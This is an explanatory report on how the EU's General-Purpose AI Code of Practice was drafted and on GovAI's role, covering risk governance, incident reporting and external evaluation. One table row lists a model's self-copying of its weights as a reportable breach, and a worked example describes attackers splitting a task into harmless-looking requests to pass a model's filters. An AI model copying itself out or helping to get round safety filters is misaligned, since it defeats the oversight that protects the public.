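# The Centre for the Governance of AI and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

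## What was the Code of Practice, and who from GovAI worked on it?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, in the European Union. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text between September 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed them and organised the work. One of the thirteen was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research institute with entities in the UK and the US.

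### Why the AI Act needed a code

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The rules are short and general. Under Article 53, every provider (a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market) must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Their providers must also evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A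 provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate other models that it finds equally capable or influential.

These articles do not specify how much testing is enough, or who inside the company should be accountable for the result. In EU product law, such detail usually comes from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. No such standard existed for general-purpose models, so the legislators allowed providers, under Article 55, to rely on a code of practice until one appears. Neither the Council nor the Parliament had proposed codes of practice for these models. Negotiators added them in the closed final talks, apparently after the governments of Italy, France and Germany had called in November 2023 for "mandatory self-regulation" through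 codes of conduct.

Signing the Code creates no new legal duties. The European Commission describes the Code as guidance on obligations that providers already have, but signing changes how the Commission checks compliance. For signatories, the AI Office concentrates on whether they follow the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this gives them less administrative work and more legal certainty. Providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The AI company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must find its own way to show that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Even for a full signatory, following the Code helps demonstrate compliance but does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard would.

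The AI Office also promised that, until 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. From that date, the Commission could impose fines. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies had a reason to help make the Code work, because the Commission could write common rules itself if the drafting failed or the AI Office judged the Code inadequate.

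### The timetable, from July 2024 to July 2025

Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, nine months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office started work on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited AI companies, civil society organisations, rightsholders' associations and academics to apply by 25 August to join the "plenary", the body of participants who would comment on the drafts. Independent experts could use the same form to volunteer as chairs. A public consultation ran alongside and drew almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September, the same day the Commission presented the chairs.

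The first draft followed on 14 November 2024. Participants had about two weeks to comment in writing, and the chairs received 354 submissions, by the European Commission's count. The chairs published a second draft on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. Each draft led to another round of working group meetings and separate workshops for model providers. The schedule was tight. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists working group meetings in the week of 13 January 2025, provider workshops the following week, and a plenary on 27 January to sum up. Between these meetings, the chairs met the European Parliament and the AI Board, which represents the member states.

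The first draft of the Code had 36 pages and the second had 66. The third was split into four documents and was followed by another round of comments. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, after the May deadline had passed. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By then the process had involved more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. On 1 August, one day before the rules for providers began to apply, the AI Office and the AI Board published their assessments that the Code was adequate.

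### The working groups and their chairs

The AI Office divided the plenary into four working groups. The first dealt with duties that apply to all providers, and the other three dealt with systemic risk. IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted the Commission's announcement of the people who would lead them.

| Working group | Subject | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert (co-chairs) | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
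| 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3 | Technical measures to reduce systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4 | Providers' internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Working Group 4 had the least technical of the three assignments on systemic risk. Its task was to set out policies and procedures for managing risk within a company, including tracking and reporting serious incidents. Its chair, Schaake, is a Dutch former member of the European Parliament who had moved to Stanford University, where Reuel was a doctoral candidate in computer science. Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 wrote the Safety and Security Chapter together, so no part of the final Code is attributed to Working Group 4 alone.

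The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Code, although the European AI Office's call had made the job sound like a moderator's. It asked for people who would lead the discussions, synthesise what participants submitted and see that good drafts appeared on time. They might also have to set agendas, attend workshops and report on progress. The chairs and vice-chairs presented all three drafts in their own names, and their names are on the front pages of the final chapters. The call asked participants to look for common ground, but no rule required the chairs to obtain a majority or a consensus, so they could keep a passage that most participants opposed. The AI Office gave them legal advice and followed the drafting throughout. It had also planned to name one chair as coordinator for all four groups, but never did.

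The AI Office chose the thirteen from experts who had volunteered, based on their expertise in the subject, ability to run such a process, and independence. Candidates had to declare any direct or indirect interest in the Code and could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality. The Commission said it also looked for geographical diversity and gender balance. Independent experts took part as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. The position was unpaid. According to the call, it would involve weekly commitments and stretches of intensive work from September 2024 to April 2025, but the work lasted until July.

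All of them also signed a confidentiality declaration. They may not disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030, five years after publication, unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Anderljung therefore may not say publicly which passages he wrote or argued for without that agreement.

### Markus Anderljung and GovAI

Anderljung, who is Swedish, is GovAI's Director of Policy and Research. He works on regulating the most capable AI models and on compute governance, the use of computing power as a policy tool. He was previously GovAI's deputy director and a senior consultant at the Swedish branch of the accounting firm EY. He was also seconded to the UK Cabinet Office, where he advised on the country's approach to regulating AI, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Markus Anderljung*. His 2024 publications include work on how to grade AI companies' safety frameworks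 and on how specific the rules for advanced AI should be. He and Reuel were among the many co-authors of a 2024 paper on open problems in technical AI governance.

The Commission's announcement did not mention that Anderljung was a director at GovAI when he joined the drafting. Its biography of him mentioned GovAI only as a place where he had previously been deputy director. The wording closely follows GovAI's own biography of him, which gives his current title in the heading, so the omission may be a copying error.

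The EU did not pay the vice-chairs, so it matters who funded GovAI. The institute dates its work back to 2016 and was once part of the University of Oxford. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives its mission as helping "institutions make better AI governance decisions", which it pursues through research and fellowships for people entering the field. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the mission instead as helping decision-makers "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI". Until 2024, GovAI's fiscal sponsor was Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for projects linked to the effective altruism movement, which also ran many of GovAI's administrative functions. GovAI separated from it that year and became a US charity with a British subsidiary. Anderljung sits on the subsidiary's board.

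Philanthropy pays for most of what GovAI does. Its large donors for 2024 included Frank Batten IV, the Waking Up Foundation and two grantmakers, Longview Philanthropy and Open Philanthropy, as well as several people or organisations that GovAI did not name. For 2025 it listed Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview. Spending almost doubled between 2024 and 2025, from US$6.07 million to US$11.9 million, and the full-time staff grew from about 30 at the end of 2024 to 40 a year later. No AI company is among the named donors, but the list is incomplete because some donors are anonymous. GovAI has said it wants to reduce its dependence on a fairly small number of donors.

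GovAI had working contacts with AI companies in the same two years. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a number of developers promised to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a company defines what level of risk it considers unacceptable and how it will stay below that level. GovAI gave some of these companies feedback on their frameworks and continued to advise companies in 2025. It has not named the companies it advised. In November 2024, the month of the Code's first draft, GovAI and the UK's AI Security Institute held a conference on such frameworks, with about 100 participants from companies, universities and civil society.

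These contacts matter for the Code because a signatory that provides a model with systemic risk must write a document much like a safety framework. GovAI was advising companies on how to design these frameworks while its research director helped to write what the EU would expect of the companies. An adviser who has seen several companies' drafts knows what is practical, but is also close to the firms the Code will bind. Under the call, independence depended on the candidate's personal interests, and the public criteria contained no separate rule about an employer's dealings with providers.

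### The other GovAI staff

In its annual reports, GovAI links only Anderljung by name to the drafting of the Code. It lists the Code among the initiatives that drew on its researchers' work and expertise in 2024. It adds that a number of these researchers provided research and expertise as the EU began to implement the AI Act, particularly on models with systemic risk. The reports do not include the number of people who worked on the Code itself or the time they spent on it.

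The reports do name one channel for advice to the Commission, the Joint Research Centre, which is the Commission's in-house scientific service. GovAI staff gave expert opinions through it on the scope of the AI Act from 2024 onwards. Scope concerns which models fall under the rules, when a model counts as posing systemic risk, and which company is the provider if one firm modifies another's model. These questions are separate from the content of the Code, and the Commission answered them in its own guidelines, published in July 2025, about a week after the Code. GovAI has not disclosed what its staff advised or whether the guidelines drew on that advice.

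GovAI reported that several people who had completed its fellowship and visiting programmes took jobs in 2024 at institutions including the AI Office. They had left GovAI by then, and nothing in its report connects them with the Code.

Article 50 of the AI Act, which covers telling people when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at AI-generated content, has a separate code of practice on marking and labelling that content. The European Commission planned to start drafting this code in October 2025 and finish in about ten months. Alan Chan, a GovAI researcher who studies AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), published a paper in 2025 on how Article 50 might apply to what agents do online. GovAI reported that he had begun to engage with the labelling code by early 2026.

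## What did the Code say about providers' internal risk management?

Five of the ten Commitments in the Safety and Security Chapter concern how a provider organises itself. They cover the Framework (Commitment 1), reports to the AI Office (7), responsibility inside the company (8), serious incidents (9) and documentation (10). The chapter's glossary calls these "governance mitigations", separate from safety mitigations, such as filtering a model's outputs, and from security mitigations, which protect the model from theft.

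Nine people from the three working groups on systemic risk, including Samwald and Bengio, signed the chapter jointly, and the title page of their *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does not specify who wrote which part. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) shows which group covered which subject, because its sections carry the groups' titles. Working Group 4's section had eight Measures, on ownership of risk, checks on the Framework, independent testing, incidents, whistleblowing, notifications, documentation and publication. The rules for the Framework came before all three groups' sections, and the rules for model reports were in Working Group 3's. Commitments 8, 9 and 10 therefore come mainly from Working Group 4's section, while Commitments 1 and 7 have mixed origins. The drafts do not attribute any clause to Anderljung or any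 other individual.

### The Framework and the Model Report

A signatory writes a Framework for the whole company and a Model Report for each model, although one report may cover several closely related models. In the Framework, the company defines "systemic risk tiers", which are based mainly on what a model can do. A model might reach one tier, for example, if it could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The company describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must also state who is responsible for managing risk, and whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to release a model.

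Companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) argued that fixing the criteria in advance stops a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a launch, but this is only partly true because a signatory may change its Framework. If it does, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days.

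After notifying the Commission that a model meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk, a provider must approve its Framework within four weeks and at least two weeks before release. It then reviews the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is inadequate or is not being followed properly. The review covers any instances in which the provider did not follow the Framework, and whether the Framework suits the models expected over the next year. The drafters removed the separate adherence check from the third draft after providers complained about paperwork, but restored it in the final text.

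The Model Report contains the company's case for releasing a particular model. The company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would fail, and how it decided to release the model. It includes its test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can interpret the results independently. The company also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

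The AI Office receives this report but does not approve the release. Under the first draft, providers would have sent their reports before making the decisions the reports covered. Providers worried that this implied they needed approval, so the second draft made the report due by the day of release. The final text also lets a provider deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it files a shorter interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The AI Office may therefore see the full safety case only after the model is on the market.

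Companies must update a Model Report when something materially undermines its reasoning. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the update before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

### Who answers for systemic risk inside the company

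Under Commitment 8, a signatory defines who is responsible for systemic risk at every level, from the board to the teams that build the models. Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume sufficient.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or a suitable independent body |
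| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to incidents | Executives who run research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the risk owners, including through risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

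The arrangement separates the executives who build and sell models from the person who checks their risks. It resembles the "three lines" model used in corporate risk management, in which business managers, risk specialists and internal auditors have distinct roles. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cited that model. A company may choose another structure if it shows that the structure fulfils the Measure. Smaller companies can give oversight to a single board member.

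The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also let a company qualify by following one of several existing standards, such as ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management. The final text omits this option, although a recital (an introductory clause) notes that signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the same matters. The third draft also required internal audit to be organisationally independent of executive management, but the final version does not.

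Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of the staff, money, information and computing power that people with these responsibilities need, but it sets no minimum amounts. Measure 8.3 adds a duty to promote "a healthy risk culture". Examples include leaders who explain the Framework to staff, employees who can challenge decisions, pay or other incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns. Because these are only examples, the absence of any one of them would not by itself prove that a company had broken its commitment.

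### Serious incidents, records and publication

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Commitment 9, signatories also report serious cybersecurity breaches. The reporting deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

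| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The weights are the numerical values that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A company must report an incident even when it has only a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the company's response. The company can add its analysis of root causes later. It sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report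 within 60 days after that. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Companies also have to look for incidents. They review sources such as police and media reports, social media and research papers, and they tell users and business customers how to report problems.

Under Commitment 10, signatories also keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after its release, and give them to the AI Office on request. They publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove sensitive commercial information.

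This duty became weaker during drafting. The second draft would have required signatories to publish, at a minimum, redacted versions of both documents or similar ones. To bring the text closer to the Act, the drafters changed this in the third draft to require publication only where necessary. CSET criticised the result because it sharply limits public scrutiny of companies' safety practices. Outside researchers will often have to rely on the AI Office to notice a weak safety case.

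### A worked example

Suppose an invented company, Halden AI, is training a model that will pass the compute threshold. It notifies the Commission on Monday 3 May and plans to release the model on Monday 5 July.

Halden first assigns the roles in Measure 8.1. A risk committee of its board handles oversight, and the heads of research and product are responsible for the risks. The head of research offers to serve as chief risk officer as well, but Halden declines because its arrangement would no longer be presumed sufficient if one person held both jobs. It hires someone else as chief risk officer and asks its head of internal audit to report to the board on whether the process works.

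The Framework is due on 31 May, four weeks after the notice, because that is earlier than the other deadline of 21 June, two weeks before release. Halden approves the Framework on Wednesday 26 May and gives the AI Office access by Wednesday 2 June. The Model Report is due by 5 July. If Halden needs more time and the AI Office accepts that Halden is acting in good faith, it can send an interim report and deliver the full one by 26 July.

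On 10 September, Halden learns that criminals used the model to break into a hospital group's network and steal patient records. This is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the initial report is due by 15 September. If the attack had irreversibly disrupted the hospitals, which count as critical infrastructure, the report would have been due by 12 September. If Halden reports on 15 September and the case is still open, the first update is due by 13 October.

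Halden's engineers find that the attackers split their task into harmless-looking requests, which passed the model's filters. Halden had relied on those filters when it argued that the risk was acceptable, so it must redo the risk assessment and update the Model Report. It changes the filters and resolves the incident on 20 November. The final report, with the root cause analysis, is due by 19 January. Halden keeps the incident records for at least five years.

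### Incident reporting grew stronger

The first two drafts contained no fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies would have reported "without undue delay", the Act's own phrase. Commenters on the second draft wanted clearer timelines, and many suggested different deadlines for different cases. The drafters adapted the third draft's limits of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days from the Act's incident rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices.

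The final text kept those numbers and extended the duty to suspected links between the model and each type of harm. The minimum period for keeping incident records rose from 12 months in the second draft to 36 months in the third and five years in the final version. However, the ten-day limit covered "grave harm to a person's physical integrity" in the third draft but covers only deaths in the final text, so a grave injury that the victim survives now appears to fall under the 15-day limit.

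The rules on near misses, cases in which a serious incident almost happened, changed more between drafts. The first draft had companies report them, while the second only encouraged it. The third required companies to include known near misses in their reports on actual incidents. The unsigned position paper *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, filed in the German parliament's lobby register, called for removing this requirement, arguing that its scope was unclear and went beyond the Act. The drafters softened it instead. Signatories now report patterns from their monitoring that they can reasonably connect to the incident, such as data on near misses.

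### Whistleblower protection grew weaker

In the first draft, signatories promised to set up whistleblowing channels and to "afford appropriate whistleblowing protections". The second draft added detail from the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, such as acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. This applied to companies with more than 50 employees, and the draft encouraged smaller ones to do the same.

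Some commenters feared that a summary of the directive would cause legal confusion if its wording differed from the original. Others objected that the directive did not cover companies with fewer than 50 employees. The drafters responded with a short Commitment in the third draft. It committed signatories of every size to "not retaliating against any worker" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks.

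The third draft had companies promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers, but the final chapter has no separate Commitment on whistleblowers. Measure 8.3 instead lists non-retaliation, along with yearly reminders of the company's whistleblower policy, as a possible sign that a company is keeping its more general promise of a healthy risk culture. The description of retaliation is broader than in the third draft and now includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, poor evaluations and hostile working conditions.

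The directive still applies by law, so employees of larger companies in the EU keep its protections. The change matters most for people at small developers outside the directive's scope, who lost the explicit commitment the third draft would have given them. In a statement published with the final text, the drafters described whistleblower protection as a remaining legal gap.

### The dispute over external assessment

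Independent testing before release caused more disagreement than either of these subjects. Under the first draft, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or other outside evaluators. The Decoder pointed out in *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* that the AI Act did not provide for such external audits.

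Providers based their main legal objection on Recital 114 of the Act, which lets companies test their models internally or externally, as appropriate. The paper in the German lobby register therefore argued that the Code should encourage outside assessment rather than require it. It added that few outsiders could assess systemic risks in models, that the science of evaluation was young, and that there were no agreed criteria for judging whether an external test was valid. It also said a mandate would use limited resources without a clear benefit. Providers had earlier told the drafters that compulsory testing could in practice become a pre-approval system, and that some evaluators might not protect trade secrets.

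Other participants pressed for mandatory testing before release. In the third draft, the drafters argued that involving outsiders can bring in expertise that a company lacks and provides independent assurance about its risk assessments. The evidence on companies' own testing supports this. CSET cited a report that fewer than half of the firms reviewed disclosed substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A company that is about to launch a product also has a commercial reason to accept a reassuring result.

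The drafters changed the duty several times in response. In the second draft, a company needed outside assessors only for risks where it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or where it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. If it found no suitable assessor, it could rely on its own work and explain why. The third draft required outside assessment for all identified risks, except for models similar to, or safely derived from, existing ones. The requirement would not start until November 2025, so that companies had time to find assessors, and they could reject any who would not protect confidential information.

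The final text has no such delay. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to their own tests. A company can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the chapter appeared. The model must bring no materially different risk scenarios and score no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The second is when the company searches early, such as through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds no qualified evaluator. It must then count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

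The duty is more definite than in the first draft and stricter than in the second, under which a company only had to explain a failed search. It is narrower in scope than in the third draft, which covered outside assessments of systemic risk in general, including model evaluations. The final text covers only the evaluations, so outsiders need not review the company's wider reasoning about how harm might occur.

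The final Code is more detailed than the first draft about testing after release. The first draft had a general promise to "enable meaningful independent testing". Under Measure 3.5 of the final Code, a signatory must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must also be able to see any chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning the model writes before answering. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. The company does not have to give this access for models that qualify as similarly safe or safer.

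A provider that prefers internal testing can decline to sign the Code, which somewhat weakens the legal objection. The shortage of evaluators is a more serious problem, and the drafters addressed it with an exception for providers whose search for evaluators fails. That exception leaves much to the provider, which runs the search and judges whether applicants are qualified. The provider must justify the outcome in its Model Report, so the AI Office can challenge a weak search, but possibly only after the model has gone on sale.

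## What positions did GovAI researchers take, and does the Code reflect them?

GovAI researchers had published proposals on several of the Code's main subjects before drafting began in September 2024. Markus Anderljung co-wrote three papers, published between April and July 2024, on how specific regulation should be, how much risk is acceptable and what companies should report. Jonas Schuett, who now uses the name Jonas Freund and leads GovAI's risk management team, co-wrote two of them. He also argued in a solo paper in 2023 that AI developers need internal auditors. The papers give the views of their authors, some of whom worked elsewhere, and not an official GovAI position.

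The final Code matches much of this work but leaves out several of its stronger proposals, such as outside audits of whether a company follows its own safety policy. Many of the ideas it includes were already in companies' safety frameworks, the AI Act or ordinary corporate practice, so a match with a GovAI paper is weak evidence that the idea came from GovAI.

### General principles or specific rules

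*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares general principles, such as requiring a company to make its systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as prescribing the exact test a model must pass. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to change but take more work to enforce, because someone has to judge each company's interpretation.

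The authors argued that lawmakers should decide how specific to make each requirement separately. A requirement can be specific if people understand the risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it. Lawmakers should also consider how much companies need legal certainty and whether companies' interests match the public's. They then have to decide which body should fill in the details, based on its expertise, how quickly it can update its rules and how far industry dominates it.

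The paper applied these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023. Four of those practices show how the paper's advice compares with the Code.

| Practice | Advice of Schuett and colleagues | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Keep general, because experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate | Companies define their own risk tiers and safeguards |
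| Model evaluations | Keep general, because methods change quickly | Requires state-of-the-art methods and gives examples, but has detailed rules on outside evaluators |
| Reporting | Make specific, because regulators know what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it | Lists the contents of reports and sets deadlines |
| Controls on training data | Keep general for now | Names data filtering as one possible safeguard |

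The Code is therefore close to the paper on where to be general and where to be specific. However, the paper itself shows that the idea of a safety framework had other origins. The research organisation METR had developed it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted versions. Another source was the promises that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024. The drafters could have built the Code around a safety framework without reading anything by GovAI.

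The authors assumed that developers knew most about safety but had commercial reasons to spend too little on it. They thought regulators lacked the knowledge to write detailed rules but could more easily judge whether a company's own plan was adequate. They therefore recommended that regulators supervise companies closely, rather than leave them alone with general principles, and rapidly build expertise, with more specific rules as good practice emerged. They suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

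GovAI researchers also wanted independent auditors to verify that companies had followed their safety policies. The Code does not require this. Each signatory reviews its own adherence to its Framework, and the mandatory outside evaluations cover only the model. According to GovAI's annual report for 2025, its researchers returned to the subject that year and proposed third-party compliance reviews.

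American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It began with specific rules and became more principle-based from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues noted that early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did, because the US military had developed the technology. AI regulators, by contrast, start out knowing less than the companies, which is a reason to begin with principles but also makes supervision harder.

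### How much risk is acceptable

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguished three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is easy to apply early in development, but the amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to danger. The researchers would use it only to pick out models that need closer attention. A capability threshold describes a model ability that calls for extra safeguards, such as being able to help someone acquire a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

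Risk thresholds are the most principled of the three, because they concern the harm society wants to avoid. Setting one in advance also makes it harder for a company to persuade itself later that a risky launch is acceptable. But nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

The authors therefore recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. For example, a company might decide that its model may increase the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon by no more than 0.01 percentage points. It would map the ways the model could help, then estimate how capable the model would have to be to add that much risk. Reaching that level of capability would trigger stronger safeguards.

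The Code's risk tiers are based mainly on capabilities in much the same way, and companies may add risk estimates to them. Under the European Commission's final text, companies must separately estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". They must also leave a safety margin in case their tests underestimate the model or their safeguards fail.

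A signatory must justify its view that its tiers keep risk acceptable, but it never has to put a figure on how much harm it would accept. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to start experimenting with explicit limits, but thought regulators were the most legitimate bodies to set them eventually. Experts whom GovAI researchers later surveyed generally agreed that several stakeholders should set thresholds for advanced AI, whereas under the Code the company sets them alone.

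The similarities are weak evidence of influence, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already using capability thresholds, and the Seoul commitments mentioned both capabilities and estimates of risk. The duty to estimate likelihood looks more distinctive, because the paper had criticised companies for focusing on whether a harm was possible and neglecting how likely it was. But that duty could have come from the AI Act, which defines risk in terms of probability and severity. Risk acceptance was also not among the eight subjects in Working Group 4's section of the first draft.

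One provision of the Code fits badly with GovAI's later work. In 2025, GovAI researchers raised concerns about company policies that allow weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but the exemption means that one company's open release can reduce the protection another company has promised.

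### Independent checks inside the company

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, pointed out that non-executive directors work part-time and rely on information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. An internal audit team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, so the head of audit can tell directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are.

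Schuett gave the example of a safety framework that requires a company to pause development if its safeguards are inadequate. A pause would be very expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company was following the framework or only appearing to. They could also challenge biased interpretations of test results and give whistleblowers someone to approach in confidence.

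Schuett acknowledged that audits can delay releases, that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both AI and auditing. Studies in other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but they do not show how well it would work at AI developers. Schuett knew of none that had set up an internal audit function.

This paper is the closest match to Working Group 4's part of the Code. Schuett observed that leading developers did not seem to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit function, and the model arrangement in Measure 8.1 includes all three. But he took the structure from the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies already use, so anyone familiar with corporate risk management could have proposed it.

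The final text is also weaker than Schuett's proposal. His definition of internal audit includes independence from senior management, which the drafters stopped requiring after the third draft. The Code lets companies assign assurance to someone other than an internal auditor, and it does not make auditors a contact point for whistleblowers.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, read Commitment 8 as requiring a company to make someone responsible for assurance and to report the results to its board, while leaving the structure and choice of auditor open. An in-house team can see sensitive information with less risk of leaks, but it may be less independent than an outside firm. The authors favoured combining the two, with an internal head of audit who brings in specialists.

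How often to audit is another open question, because Commitment 8 sets no schedule. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three could appear between annual audits. They found that checks on dangerous capabilities go out of date fastest, while checks on governance last longer and cost less. They credit Schuett as among the first to argue for internal audit at AI developers. They worked at Arcadia Impact, not GovAI, but thanked Aidan Homewood, a GovAI research scholar, for advice.

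### Who receives safety information

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers send different information to different recipients. Governments would receive the most, including details of current and planned training runs. Other developers and independent experts would learn about dangerous capabilities, incidents and safeguards, but not about commercially sensitive methods. Two of the paper's ten authors, Anderljung and Lennart Heim, worked at GovAI. Others came from Google DeepMind, universities and other research institutes.

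Under this proposal, a developer that discovered criminals using its model to write malware, for example, would describe the misuse to other developers without revealing the model's architecture or training data. Only developers that contributed reports would receive them, which would give each company a reason to join.

The authors recognised that reports could damage a company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. A duty to disclose test results could discourage some developers from testing rigorously. They suggested removing companies' names from some of the reports that competitors would see. Where reporting was compulsory, they proposed legal protection for companies that took part and penalties for deliberate or negligent misreporting.

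The Code's Model Reports and incident reports cover much of the same information as the authors' categories. But the authors designed those categories to align broadly with the AI Act, a US executive order and British proposals, so the overlap also has sources outside GovAI.

The main difference is that signatories report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, but do not promise to warn other developers. An introductory clause recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods but does not require it. If one company discovers a dangerous weakness that competing models share, the competitors may not learn of it unless the company or the AI Office tells them. The Code also treats near misses more narrowly than Kolt and colleagues wanted, and it offers no general protection from liability.

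### What the drafters asked for in July 2025

On the day the European Commission published the final Code, the nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the Safety and Security Chapter, including Anderljung, issued a joint statement. They called their own chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", but most of the statement concerned what the Commission still had to do.

They wanted the Commission to announce a procedure for reviewing the chapter at regular intervals, such as every two years. Regular dates would make changes more predictable for companies. Independent experts and other interested groups would contribute, though the reviews could be lighter than the original drafting. The AI Office would issue guidance between reviews, and emergency updates could take effect immediately in very rare cases.

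To fill the gap in whistleblower protection, they recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. People who used it could remain anonymous and would have the same rights as those who report through national channels, including set response times. The channel would not restore the third draft's promise against retaliation.

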